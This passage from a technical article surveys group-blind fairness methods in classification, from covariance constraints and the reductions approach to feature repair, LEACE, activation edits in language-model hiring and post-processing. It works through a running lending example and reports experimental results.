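Logistic regression with zero covariance would choose the first rule, because it estimates that middling northerners and weak southerners have about a 54% chance of repaying. But a lender with money for only 1,000 loans would have to use the second, which narrowly fails the 80% rule. The third has the same ratio as the unconstrained rule, with the groups reversed. The intercept adds the same amount to everyone's score, so it never affects the difference between the groups' average scores. Lohaus, Perrot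 and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, prove this for the constraint in general.

They also tested the constraint on real data, with the protected attribute removed from the features. The table compares models trained without the covariance constraint to models trained with it set to require perfect fairness. "Flexible" models use a radial basis function kernel, which allows curved decision boundaries. The last column gives the error rate of a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

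| Data and model | Difference in average scores | Parity gap (points) | Error rate | Same prediction for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, flexible | 0.52 → 0.02 | 21 → 20 | 18% → 18% | 24% |
| Adult, linear | 0.86 → 0.00 | 25 → 0 | 19% → 24% | 24% |
| CelebA, linear | 0.51 → 0.02 | 25 → 21 | 16% → 16% | 48% |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.59 → 0.03 | 17 → 3 | 19% → 23% | 48% |
| Dutch census, flexible | 0.50 → 0.07 | 16 → 13 | 19% → 20% | 48% |
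| Compas, linear | 0.47 → 0.01 | 20 → 3 | 34% → 42% | 46% |

In the first row, the constraint had almost exactly the intended effect on the scores but barely changed the decisions. Results on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with written labels, show that this can happen with linear models too. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by greatly changing the scores of a few people, like the applicant whose score rose from 1 to 5. A simple model has less freedom to do this. In their experiments on Adult, the limit on the model's complexity affected the gap more than the fairness limit did.

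Real data often contain a few people with extreme scores. Yao and colleagues found that 7.6% of people in Adult and 5.1% in Compas were unusually far from the boundary, nearly all on the positive side. These people can dominate an average score even though each counts only once in an approval rate.

### Equalising error rates

Zafar and colleagues adapted the covariance constraint to cases with trustworthy labels. They used it to address what they call disparate mistreatment, which occurs when a classifier's error rates differ between groups. Equalising both the false positive and false negative rates amounts to equalized odds.

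The new constraint counts only mistakes. If the labels are $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, then $y\,d_\theta(x)$ is positive for a correct decision and negative for a wrong one. The method replaces the score in the covariance formula with

$$g_\theta(y,x) = \min(0,\; y\,d_\theta(x)).$$

A correctly classified person contributes zero, and a misclassified person contributes a negative number that grows in magnitude with their distance from the decision boundary. The method equalises false positive rates alone by setting $g_\theta$ to zero for everyone whose true label is positive, and false negative rates alone by setting it to zero for everyone whose true label is negative. As before, $z$ appears only in training.

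The resulting constraint is a difference between two convex functions and is no longer convex. Good approximate methods exist for such problems, but they can't guarantee the best solution. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes both kinds of constraint, which replace the yes-or-no decision with either the whole score or only its negative part. Using only the negative part follows decisions more closely, because a comfortable approval no longer counts for more than a narrow one, but large negative scores can still distort the constraint.

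Zafar and colleagues used artificial data to measure how much accuracy a constrained classifier loses when it can't use group membership at prediction time. In their first test, an unconstrained classifier was 85% accurate, with false positive rates of 25% in one group and 6% in the other, and equal false negative rates. The constrained classifier that didn't use group membership reduced the difference in false positive rates to 2 points and kept the false negative rates equal, but its accuracy fell to 80%. A version that could use group membership stayed at 85%.

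That comparison overstates the blind classifier's disadvantage. The group-aware version equalised false positive rates by creating a 25-point gap in false negative rates. When Zafar and colleagues required both rates to be equal, Hardt and colleagues' method, another that uses the attribute at prediction, was also 80% accurate. In a second test, the blind classifier was about 5 points less accurate than the group-aware methods, whichever rates they equalised.

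Narrowing the gap between groups in one error rate can also make the gap in the other much wider. In a third test, one group had higher rates of both errors, with a gap of 25 points in false positives and 14 in false negatives. Constraining only false negatives cut that gap to 4 points but widened the gap in false positives to 55. With both constraints, the gaps were 1 and 6 points, but accuracy fell from 80% to 69%.

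### The reductions approach

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, constrain the classifier's decisions directly rather than substitutes such as average scores. Their method turns fair classification into a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes count more than others. It works with any learning algorithm that can weight mistakes this way, including logistic regression and decision trees.

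The method treats training as a game between a learner, which chooses a classifier, and an opponent, which sets penalties for differences between the groups. If the classifier approves too many people from group A, the opponent raises the penalty for approvals in group A and lowers it for approvals in group B. The learner then trains again with the new penalties. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing strategy.

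For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, the opponent adds some amount $\delta$ to the cost of every approval in group A and subtracts the same amount in group B. Before these adjustments, a wrong decision has a cost of 1 and a right one has a cost of 0. The table shows a round of the game with $\delta = 0.3$. The last column is the difference between the costs of approving and rejecting, which the learning algorithm uses to weight each past case.

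| Past borrower | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Better decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 0.3 | 1 | Approve | 0.7 |
| Group A, defaulted | 1.3 | 0 | Refuse | 1.3 |
| Group B, repaid | −0.3 | 1 | Approve | 1.3 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.7 | 0 | Refuse | 0.7 |

Suppose that the lender in the running example has unlimited money and past data on applicants just like the current ones. The 440 weak southerners include 176 who repaid and 264 who defaulted, so an ordinary classifier refuses them all. But 400 of them belong to group B. After reweighting, those who repaid have a total weight of

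$$16 \times 0.7 + 160 \times 1.3 = 219.2,$$

and those who defaulted have

$$24 \times 1.3 + 240 \times 0.7 = 199.2.$$

The learner now approves all weak southerners. Its decisions for the other five kinds of applicant stay the same, although it now approves middling northerners only narrowly. The classifier approves 84% of group A and 90% of group B.

The opponent then lowers $\delta$. Once $\delta$ falls below about 0.244, the learner refuses the weak southerners again, and the gap returns to 30 points in group A's favour. No value of $\delta$ leads the learner to a deterministic classifier with equal approval rates, because the learner can't distinguish between weak southerners and so approves or refuses all of them together.

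The solution is to mix the two classifiers. If the lender uses the generous one for five applications in six, chosen at random, and the strict one for the sixth, the average gap is

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times (-6) + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 30 = 0.$$

This is the optimal blind rule for a lender with unlimited money. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm finds such mixtures by averaging the classifiers from all rounds of the game. It decides each case with one of these classifiers, picked at random. Group membership affects the costs in training, but every classifier in the mixture uses only the features.

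The method guarantees that, with high probability, the mixture's error rate is close to that of the best fair mixture the learner could build, and its violation of the constraint is close to the permitted limit. For most common types of model, both margins shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases. The fairness margin depends on the number of cases in each group, so it is wide when one group is small. The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best classifier for each set of costs. Logistic regression minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of mistakes, so in practice the guarantee is only approximate.

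Agarwal and colleagues compared the method with the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues and with two ways of altering the training data. It generally matched or beat them all on the Adult, Compas, law school and Dutch census data. However, the researchers gave every method the protected attribute as a feature to make the comparison even. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how accurate the method is when the classifier has to be group-blind.

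A random decision is hard to explain to the person who receives it. Two weak southerners with identical applications could get different answers, and one of them might get a loan just by applying again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest instead trying a grid of penalties and keeping the single best classifier. In the lending example, this method would probably choose the generous classifier, with its 6-point gap. *FIFA* (2022) points out that this is more practical for large models, because the mixture requires the lender to store every model from the game. But the grid grows quickly with the number of groups. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

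Users can also misread the fairness limit. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which documents the grid search in the open-source toolkit AIF360, the difference between two groups can be up to twice the limit the user sets. The limit applies to the distance between each group's rate and the overall rate, so if the overall approval rate is 50%, a limit of 5 points would allow group rates of 45% and 55%.

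### Penalties in neural networks

A neural network can have millions of weights, and retraining it for every round of a game is expensive. A cheaper approach is to add a penalty to the loss and train once. Let $s_\theta(x)$ be the network's estimate, between 0 and 1, that an applicant will repay, and let $\ell$ measure how badly an estimate fits the label. A simple version minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ell(s_\theta(x_i),y_i) + \rho\left(\frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a}s_\theta(x_i)-\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i:\,A_i=b}s_\theta(x_i)\right)^2.$$

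The expression in the large brackets is the gap between the groups' average scores, and $\rho$ sets how much weight it gets. In the lending example, accurate scores average 0.71 in group A and 0.56 in group B, so the squared gap is 0.0225.

At each step, training adjusts the weights to reduce the total. If group A has the higher average score, the penalty pushes its scores down and group B's up, while the first term pulls all the scores back towards the labels. The network can separate the groups only through their features, so in practice it lowers the scores of people whose features resemble those of group A. The penalty's effect weakens as the gap narrows, so some gap usually remains unless $\rho$ is very large. To aim for equal opportunity, a lender would average only over people who repaid. The protected attribute $A$ is never an input to the network and appears in the penalty, which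 the lender discards after training.

Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, a single extreme value can't dominate an average, as it can in the covariance constraint. But groups with equal average scores can still receive unequal decisions. If everyone in group A has a score of 0.6, while half of group B has 0.9 and the other half 0.3, both groups average 0.6 and the penalty is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves all of group A but only half of group B.

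One remedy is to make the scores in the penalty more like decisions. A network usually computes its score by putting a number $d$ through the sigmoid function $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. Yao and colleagues use $\sigma(wd)$ in the penalty instead, where a larger $w$ makes the curve steeper. With $w = 8$, the scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 become about 0.96, 1.00 and 0.00. The group averages are then 0.96 and 0.50, so the penalty measures a gap of 46 points. A very steep curve has the same problem as approval rates, because it is nearly flat except at the boundary and gives the algorithm little guidance.

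Yao and colleagues tested this on linear models. The steeper curve left smaller gaps than the covariance constraint on all three data sets: 2.9 points versus 6.0 on Adult, 1.4 versus 3.7 on Bank, and 3.0 versus 3.9 on Compas. Its accuracy was less than a point lower in each case. It also left smaller gaps than the reductions approach on Bank and Compas, at similar accuracy, but not clearly on Adult. This suggests that a well-chosen substitute can compete with a method that has a formal guarantee, though three small data sets are too few to rank the methods in general.

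### Failures on new data

A model can satisfy its fairness constraint on the training data and still treat new people unequally. Flexible models are especially prone to this when the constraint concerns error rates. A large network, for example, may fit every training label. It then makes no errors in either group and satisfies equalized odds exactly, so the constraint has no effect on it. It will still make errors on new people, and its training has done nothing to equalize those error rates between groups. *FIFA* adds a correction to the reductions approach, aiming to make fairness carry over better to new data when some groups are small.

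Fairness constraints are harder to satisfy for small groups, even with simple models. In the Adult dataset, only 353 people belong to the racial category "Other", and Zafar and colleagues could not fully equalise its rate of positive predictions with those of the other groups. They had a similar difficulty with the Compas dataset, where they trained on 2,639 defendants. Without constraints, their model had false positive rates of 35% for black defendants and 17% for white ones, and false negative rates of 31% and 61%. Constraining both rates reduced the false positive gap to 3 points and the false negative gap to 11, with almost no loss of accuracy. They attribute the remaining gaps to the small sample. Race was one of the features in this experiment, so it did not test a group-blind model.

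Some of the apparent unfairness on new data is just noise in the test. If a test set contains $n_a$ and $n_b$ people from the two groups, the standard error of the measured parity gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_a}+\frac{1}{n_b}}.$$

If the true rate is 50% in both groups, the standard error of the measured gap is 2.2 points with 1,000 people in each group. It rises to 5.2 points if one group has only 100 people, so a lender could easily measure a gap of 5 points for a model that has none. On Bank, where fewer than 5% of clients belong to the smaller group, Yao and colleagues' covariance constraint left an average gap of 3.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.1 across repeated runs.

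When Lohaus and colleagues checked fairness on held-out data while choosing a model's settings, the covariance constraint worked much better with flexible models, but it still failed with the linear model on CelebA. It was also no longer clear how much of the improvement came from the constraint and how much from choosing a simpler model.

### When the model collapses

The easiest way to treat two groups equally is to make the same decision about everyone. The linear model did this on the Adult dataset in Lohaus and colleagues' experiments. It had no parity gap, but its error rate was 24%, the same as that of a model that predicts a low income for every person. Reporting only its 76% accuracy and perfect parity would hide the fact that it had learned nothing.

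Training is more likely to collapse to a constant prediction when most labels are the same or when the features that predict the label also reveal the group. In the lending example, approving everyone would be right 63.5% of the time, while the most accurate group-blind rule with equal approval rates is right 66.8% of the time. An algorithm that falls slightly short of the best solution may lose most of that 3.3-point advantage.

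Training a network in small batches can add to the pressure. Suppose each batch contains 64 people, of whom three belong to the smaller group. Even if the groups have the same average score overall, their averages in a batch will differ by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected squared difference is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{3}+\frac{0.3^2}{61} \approx 0.031,$$

which is as large as the penalty for a real gap of 18 points. The network can reduce this part of the penalty only by making everyone's scores more alike. Larger batches, or batches with equal numbers from each group, reduce the effect.

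Lohaus and colleagues propose SearchFair, which controls the real gap more directly. It trains a model with a smooth penalty, measures the parity gap in the model's decisions, and adjusts the penalty's strength. The search starts with a range from no penalty to one strong enough to reverse which group has the higher approval rate, then repeatedly halves that range until the gap is close to zero. This relies on the gap changing smoothly with the penalty's strength, which they prove under conditions that include having almost nobody exactly on the decision boundary. The lending example breaks this condition because hundreds of applicants share the same features and cross the boundary together.

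SearchFair closed nearly all of the gap on most of the six data sets. Only a 2019 method by Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, also based on a two-player game, was comparable. On CelebA, SearchFair's linear model cut the gap from 25 points to 2, while its error rate rose from 16% to 19%. On Compas, it cut the gap from 20 points to 3, but its error rate rose from 34% to 45%, one point better than always predicting the same class. SearchFair's flexible model had a lower error rate on Compas, 40%, but a larger gap, 7 points. On data about crime in American communities, the linear model cut the gap from 65 points to 1, but its error rate rose from 16% to 33%, again one point better than always predicting the same class.

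## Changing the data, the representation or the scores

A lender can also train its model in the ordinary way and correct for group differences by editing the past cases before training, removing information about group from the features, or adjusting the finished model's scores. The last option suits lenders who cannot retrain the model, perhaps because another company supplies it. Not all of these methods produce a group-blind classifier.

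### Relabelling and reweighing past cases

In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) use the protected attribute to edit the training data but want the finished classifier to work without it. They consider it contradictory to base decisions on an attribute in order to make decisions independent of it.

Their example has ten job applicants. Past decisions accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 points. "Massaging" closes the gap by changing labels. An ordinary classifier first scores each applicant's chance of acceptance. The method then relabels the highest-scoring rejected women as accepted and the same number of the lowest-scoring accepted men as rejected. With $n_a$ men and $n_b$ women, the number of pairs to relabel is

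$$M = \text{gap} \times \frac{n_a n_b}{n_a+n_b} = 0.4 \times \frac{5 \times 5}{10} = 1.$$

| Applicants | Past decision | Score | Massaged decision | Weight in reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two men | Accepted | 98% | Accepted | 0.75 each |
| One man | Accepted | 89% | Accepted | 0.75 |
| One man | Accepted | 69% | **Rejected** | 0.75 |
| One man | Rejected | 30% | Rejected | 2 |
| One woman | Accepted | 93% | Accepted | 1.5 |
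| One woman | Accepted | 76% | Accepted | 1.5 |
| One woman | Rejected | 40% | **Accepted** | 0.67 |
| Two women | Rejected | 2% | Rejected | 0.67 each |

After one swap, the data have three acceptances for each sex. Reweighing gets the same balance without changing any labels. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so if sex and acceptance were independent, accepted women would make up 30% of the data. They make up only 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20, or 1.5. For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some cases and drop others. One version, preferential sampling, duplicates and drops the cases closest to the decision boundary, where discrimination is most likely to have changed the result.

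They tested the methods on the Adult data without telling the classifiers each person's sex at prediction time. A classifier that compares each person with the seven most similar past cases had a parity gap of 17.9 points, and deleting the sex column barely reduced it. Preferential sampling cut the gap to 0.1 points with a modest loss of accuracy. Massaging worked better with classifiers that are sensitive to small changes in the data. Using more past cases for each prediction raised both accuracy and the remaining gap, presumably because a few changed labels then had less influence.

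However, equal labels do not guarantee equal decisions. In the lending example, 71% of group A and 56% of group B repay, so massaging relabels 75 people in each group. It relabels defaulters in group B with strong or middling records, whom the lender would have approved anyway, and people in group A who repaid despite weak records, whom the lender would have refused anyway. A classifier trained on the new labels still approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Reweighing doesn't change any decisions either, because it raises the weighted repayment rate of weak southerners only from 40% to 46%, still below the 55% of middling northerners.

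Massaging does more when the labels themselves are biased, as with the loan officers who approved middling applicants only in group A. It would relabel all 300 middling applicants in each group, reversing the officers' decisions. The new model would approve middling applicants in the south and refuse those in the north, for approval rates of 56% and 44%. The gap falls from 48 points to 12, but the model still relies on postcode, now in the opposite direction. Neural networks trained on massaged data can also learn to tell the groups apart, as Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*

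Both methods set the size of the correction before the model makes any decisions. Zeng and colleagues instead calculate how much to resample each combination of group and label so that ordinary training produces the optimal fair classifier.

### Repairing the features

Feldman and colleagues change the features so that nobody can use them to predict group membership. They leave the labels unchanged. Suppose that the 70th percentile of credit scores is 700 in group A and 640 in group B. Their repair gives everyone at the 70th percentile of their own group a score of 670. Doing this at every percentile gives both groups the same distribution of scores and preserves everyone's rank within their group. A partial repair moves each score part of the way to its repaired value.

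The lender has to know a new applicant's group to repair their score. A score of 670 might be at the 60th percentile in group A and the 80th in group B, which would lead to different repaired scores. The classifier that uses the repaired score never receives the group, but the system as a whole still depends on it. In the lending example, approving the top 65% of repaired records would give the same decisions as separate group thresholds. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach resembles selection practices that have faced legal scrutiny. The approach is close to the race norming that Congress banned for employment tests.

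A lender could repair only the training data and feed new applicants' original features to the model. This would be group-blind, but it would no longer guarantee parity, because the original features would still differ between the groups.

Repairing one feature at a time can also miss combinations. Suppose that everyone in group A has either both a car and a mortgage or neither, while everyone in group B has exactly one of the two. If half of each group has a car and half has a mortgage, neither feature needs repair on its own, but the two together reveal everyone's group.

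### Training against an adversary

A neural network turns its inputs into a series of intermediate lists of numbers, called representations, before it reaches a decision. Adversarial training tries to produce a representation that is useful for predicting the label but useless for predicting the group. It uses an encoder $e$, which computes the representation, a predictor $f$, which estimates the label from it, and an adversary $g$, which estimates the group from it. A typical objective is

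$$\min_{e,f}\ \max_{g}\ \Big[\text{loss}_Y\big(f(e(X)),Y\big) - \rho\,\text{loss}_A\big(g(e(X)),A\big)\Big].$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the adversary to predict each person's group more accurately. The second updates the encoder and predictor to predict the label more accurately while making the adversary less accurate. A larger $\rho$ puts more weight on reducing the adversary's accuracy. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the encoder has to hide group membership among people with the same label.

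The finished classifier is group-blind because it consists only of the encoder and predictor. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, any decision based on it satisfies demographic parity. But an adversary's failure to predict the group doesn't prove that the distributions are the same, because a larger network trained later might succeed.

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues note that fair representations typically cost more accuracy than other methods, because they must make every later classifier fair instead of just one. The lending example gives an extreme case. Without adding randomness, an encoder can hide group membership completely only by merging kinds of applicant until each merged category contains as many people from group A as from group B. The most detailed way to do this is:

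| Merged category | Group A | Group B | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong north and weak south | 440 | 440 | 65% |
| All middling | 300 | 300 | 60% |
| Strong south and weak north | 260 | 260 | 65% |

Almost all the information about repayment is gone. With 1,300 loans, the lender's accuracy would be 56.0%, compared with 66.3% for the best blind rule with equal approval rates. An encoder that could add randomness might avoid the loss by outputting that rule's decisions, but then its representation would be useless for anything else.

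Training can also be unstable because the two sides of the game have opposing objectives. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* describes a more limited version, RLACE, which restricts the adversary to be linear and the defence against it to a linear transformation.

### Linear concept erasure

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the game with a formula. It takes an embedding, a list of numbers that an existing model uses to represent a text or image, and removes the information about group that a linear model could use. Let $x$ be the original embedding and $r(x)$ the edited one. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change for which

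$$E[r(X) \mid A=a] = E[r(X) \mid A=b].$$

When this condition holds, no linear predictor of group can do better than giving everyone the same estimate, under any of the usual convex measures of loss. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the embeddings, and $\Sigma$ is invertible, the edit is

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance. $P$ then keeps only the part along the line between the two groups' averages. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ returns this part to the original scale, and LEACE subtracts it from the original embedding.

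The standard version needs group labels only to find the direction, so it is group-blind at prediction. An "oracle" version is group-aware. It shifts each person's embedding according to their actual group, which allows an even smaller change.

Groups with equal averages can still differ greatly. If half of group A has a value of 2 and the other half −2, while everyone in group B has 0, both groups average 0. A linear model cannot separate the groups, but squaring the value reveals everyone's group, because the result is 4 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B.

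He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information about a sensitive attribute survives LEACE. They used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs, treating one attribute in each pair as sensitive. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear model predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUC of exactly 0.5. On new photographs, linear models scored between 0.54 and 0.55, while small neural networks scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Testing only linear models would have missed nearly all the remaining information.

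Erasure can also worsen performance on the main task when the label and the attribute are related. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and a chest tube as the sensitive attribute. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. LEACE reduced a linear model's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73 because it forces every linear score to have the same average with and without a tube, even though collapsed lungs are much more common with one. A small neural network's AUC fell only from 0.92 to 0.90.

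He and colleagues propose equalising the averages separately among images with and without a collapsed lung, which loosely resembles equalized odds. This brought the linear model's AUC back to 0.87. Neural networks could still detect tubes about as well as after ordinary LEACE.

For a linear classifier, LEACE has the same effect as the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues at its strictest setting, since both make the groups' average scores equal. With either method, the groups' approval rates can still differ.

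### Removing race and gender inside language models

A language model that reads résumés may infer an applicant's race from a name or a college. Traits like race often correspond to directions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, and engineers can remove a direction while the model runs. According to *MidSteer* (2026), a common form of this edit is a special case of LEACE in which the activations have a mean of zero, equal variances and no correlations.

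In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the idea on hiring. They took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In a simple setting, these instructions worked, and interview rates were nearly equal across versions of the same résumés.

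The differences returned when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial difference rose from 2 to 11 points. Race and gender never appeared in the models' written explanations, even when changing the candidate's name changed the decision.

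To remove the differences, Karvonen and Marks first ran the models on a separate, artificial set of texts and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, scaled by how much each activation varies, gave a direction $u$ for race and another for gender. They then changed each activation vector $v$ to

$$v' = v - \sum_{\text{race, gender}} (v \cdot u - b)\,u,$$

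where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. This moves every candidate to the same neutral position in each direction. The edit applies to every word and every layer, and does not require the candidate's race or gender.

They tested the edit on four open models because it requires access to a model's internals. The remaining differences were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically black college, although the directions came from texts that didn't use such clues. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, but a race direction found in other data still had an effect, which suggests that race played a part.

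The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

This is good evidence that the edit can stop a name from affecting a model's decisions, at least for the two racial groups and two genders in the experiment. It is not evidence of demographic parity, because Karvonen and Marks compared versions of the same résumé. Their measure would show no bias even if one group's real résumés listed less experience and led to fewer interviews. Their tests also left out detailed job descriptions, which real screening would normally include.

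### Adjusting scores with a predicted group

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) presents LinearPost, a method that corrects a model's scores after training. It starts with two ordinary models, one that predicts the label and one that predicts the group. It then finds a threshold for each group by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. This step needs only the features of a sample of people, because the two models estimate their labels and groups.

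A new applicant's threshold is the average of the group thresholds, weighted by the applicant's predicted chances of belonging to each group. With accurate models, this is the optimal blind rule. In the lending example with 1,300 loans, the thresholds would be about 0.656 for group A and 0.374 for group B. A middling northerner has an 80% chance of belonging to group A and so faces a threshold of

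$$0.8 \times 0.656 + 0.2 \times 0.374 \approx 0.6.$$

For a weak southerner, who has a 9% chance, the threshold is about 0.4. Both kinds of applicant are exactly at their thresholds, so a tiny random number that LinearPost adds to each score decides who gets a loan.

The method is technically group-blind because its decisions depend only on the features, but it explicitly infers the protected attribute from them. For every applicant, the lender computes the probability of belonging to each race or sex and uses it to set the score the applicant needs. An auditor can read these probabilities directly, whereas similar information may be present in a network trained with a fairness constraint but be much harder to find.

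Parity depends on whether the group model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true proportions. Xian and Zhao prove that an inaccurate group model can still give exact parity if its probabilities are right on average among people with the same predicted label and group probabilities. In the lending example, a group model that used only credit records would meet this condition, though accuracy would fall to 56.0%. A model that put every northerner in group A and every southerner in group B with certainty would be right more often but badly overconfident. LinearPost would then equalise approval rates between north and south, leaving rates of 74% for group A and 56% for group B.

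### Accuracy, retraining and reliability

The table compares the methods in the lending example, with 1,300 loans and perfect knowledge of the probabilities. The adversarial row assumes an encoder that hides group membership completely without adding randomness.

| Method | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Accuracy | Needs applicant's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging or reweighing | 80% | 50% | 70.5% | No |
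| Feature repair | 65% | 65% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Adversarial encoder | 65% | 65% | 56.0% | No |
| Linear erasure and a linear model | 67% | 63% | 66.9% | No |
| Blind post-processing | 65% | 65% | 66.3% | No, but infers it |

Real models have to estimate these probabilities, so the order may differ in practice. Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with adversarial training and the reductions approach, without giving any of them the protected attribute at prediction time. Their data included Adult, Compas, a census data set of 1.7 million people and 393,423 short biographies labelled with 28 occupations. The two methods that changed training could reach higher accuracy, but they usually could not make the gap as small as LinearPost could. This difference was clearest with more than two possible outcomes. Xian and Zhao attribute it largely to optimisation difficulties, because adversarial training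 was unstable and the reductions approach had to train many classifiers.

LinearPost did not always keep the gap within the limit that Xian and Zhao set. When the limit was very strict, improvements on the data used to choose the thresholds did not fully carry over to new people, and accuracy fell faster. Calibrating the group model often helped, but not on every data set. In theory, adjusting a poor model's scores can also be worse than training with a constraint from the start, because the adjustment cannot recover information that the model did not learn.

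Post-processing is the easiest method to adjust. To try a different fairness limit, the lender only has to solve the linear program again, while massaging and adversarial training require a new model each time. Linear erasure leaves the original embedding model unchanged but usually requires a new classifier on top of it. When its budget changes, a lender using post-processing has to recalculate the group thresholds rather than raise or lower everyone's threshold together, because parity at 1,300 loans does not imply parity at 1,000.

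## What constrained models do with proxies

LinearPost explicitly infers each applicant's probable group. A model trained with a fairness constraint has no such step, but it must get the same information from the features to come close to the best blind rule. In experiments on hiring, admissions and photographs, trained models did this, sometimes disadvantaging people in the group the constraint is meant to help.

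### When the features reveal the group

Lipton and colleagues begin with an extreme case, in which the features determine the protected attribute exactly. There is then some function $g$ with $A = g(X)$, and anyone can rewrite a group-aware rule $f(x, a)$ as

$$\tilde{f}(x) = f(x, g(x)).$$

The new rule has treatment parity because it takes only the features as input, yet it makes the same decision about every person as the old rule. Lipton and colleagues see no reason to regard it as less suspect than the old one. A flexible enough learning algorithm will also find such a rule without anyone intending it, because no blind rule with the same approval rates is more accurate than a pair of group thresholds.

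A conference reviewer of Lipton and colleagues' paper objected that practitioners would check for this kind of redundancy before training. Such a check would catch a column that duplicated the protected attribute. It would help less with photographs or résumés, where the information is spread across the whole input, so there is no column to delete.

Lipton and colleagues accept that exact redundancy is unlikely, but partial redundancy is common. They also point out that constrained training gives developers a reason to add features that predict the group but not the outcome. Postcode was such a feature in the lending example. Adding it made the best blind rule with equal approval rates about 10 points more accurate.

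### Hair length in a hiring model

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates to show what happens with partial redundancy. The women had five years of experience on average and the men eleven. Past employers had looked only at experience, and a candidate had a 50% chance of being hired at about ten years and a 99% chance at twelve. The data also included hair length, which did not affect hiring, but women had longer hair on average.

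They then trained a classifier with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. The classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates, with the women's rate at 105% of the men's, by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than twelve years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some men with too little experience because their hair was long.

In the data, hair length averages 17.5 units for women and 7.8 for men. The constraint requires the groups' average scores to be equal, so this difference of 9.7 units must offset a six-year gap in average experience, and each unit of hair length must count for about 0.6 years. With that weighting, a man with six years of experience and a hair length of 15 ranks just above a woman with twelve years and a hair length of 5.

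Few employers would give a model data on hair length, but the same arithmetic applies to any feature that differs between the groups and has little to do with the job, such as a hobby listed on a résumé.

### Graduate admissions

The second experiment used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. The features included test scores, country of origin and areas of interest, and the label recorded whether faculty reviewers had judged the applicant good enough. Men and women had almost the same admission rate, so Lipton and colleagues simulated discrimination by changing 25% of the admitted women's labels to rejections.

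The features predicted sex only weakly. A model trained to predict it had an AUC of 0.59, mostly thanks to differences between countries and areas of interest. The covariance constraint still used this weak information. Among the test applicants, it changed 43 admissions to rejections, and five of those 43 were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Many of the newly admitted applicants were men whose features resembled those of women.

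Five women is a small number in a test set of about 4,500 people, and most of those the constraint rejected were men. The more serious problem was that even the strongest version of the constraint raised the women's admission rate only from 71% to 78% of the men's. Group thresholds could raise it to about 100% while losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The ratios in the table compare the two groups' rates of positive predictions. A ratio above 100% means the group that originally had the lower rate now has the higher one. A positive prediction can be unfavorable, as in the credit data, where it means the model predicts a default.

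| Data | Attribute | Ratio, unconstrained | Ratio, blind constraint | Accuracy, before and after constraint | Ratio, group thresholds at the constrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 31% | 29% | 85% → 85% | 53% |
| Marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 89% → 89% | 100% |
| Credit | Sex | 88% | 85% | 82% → 74% | 100% |
| Employees leaving | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 87% → 86% | 100% |
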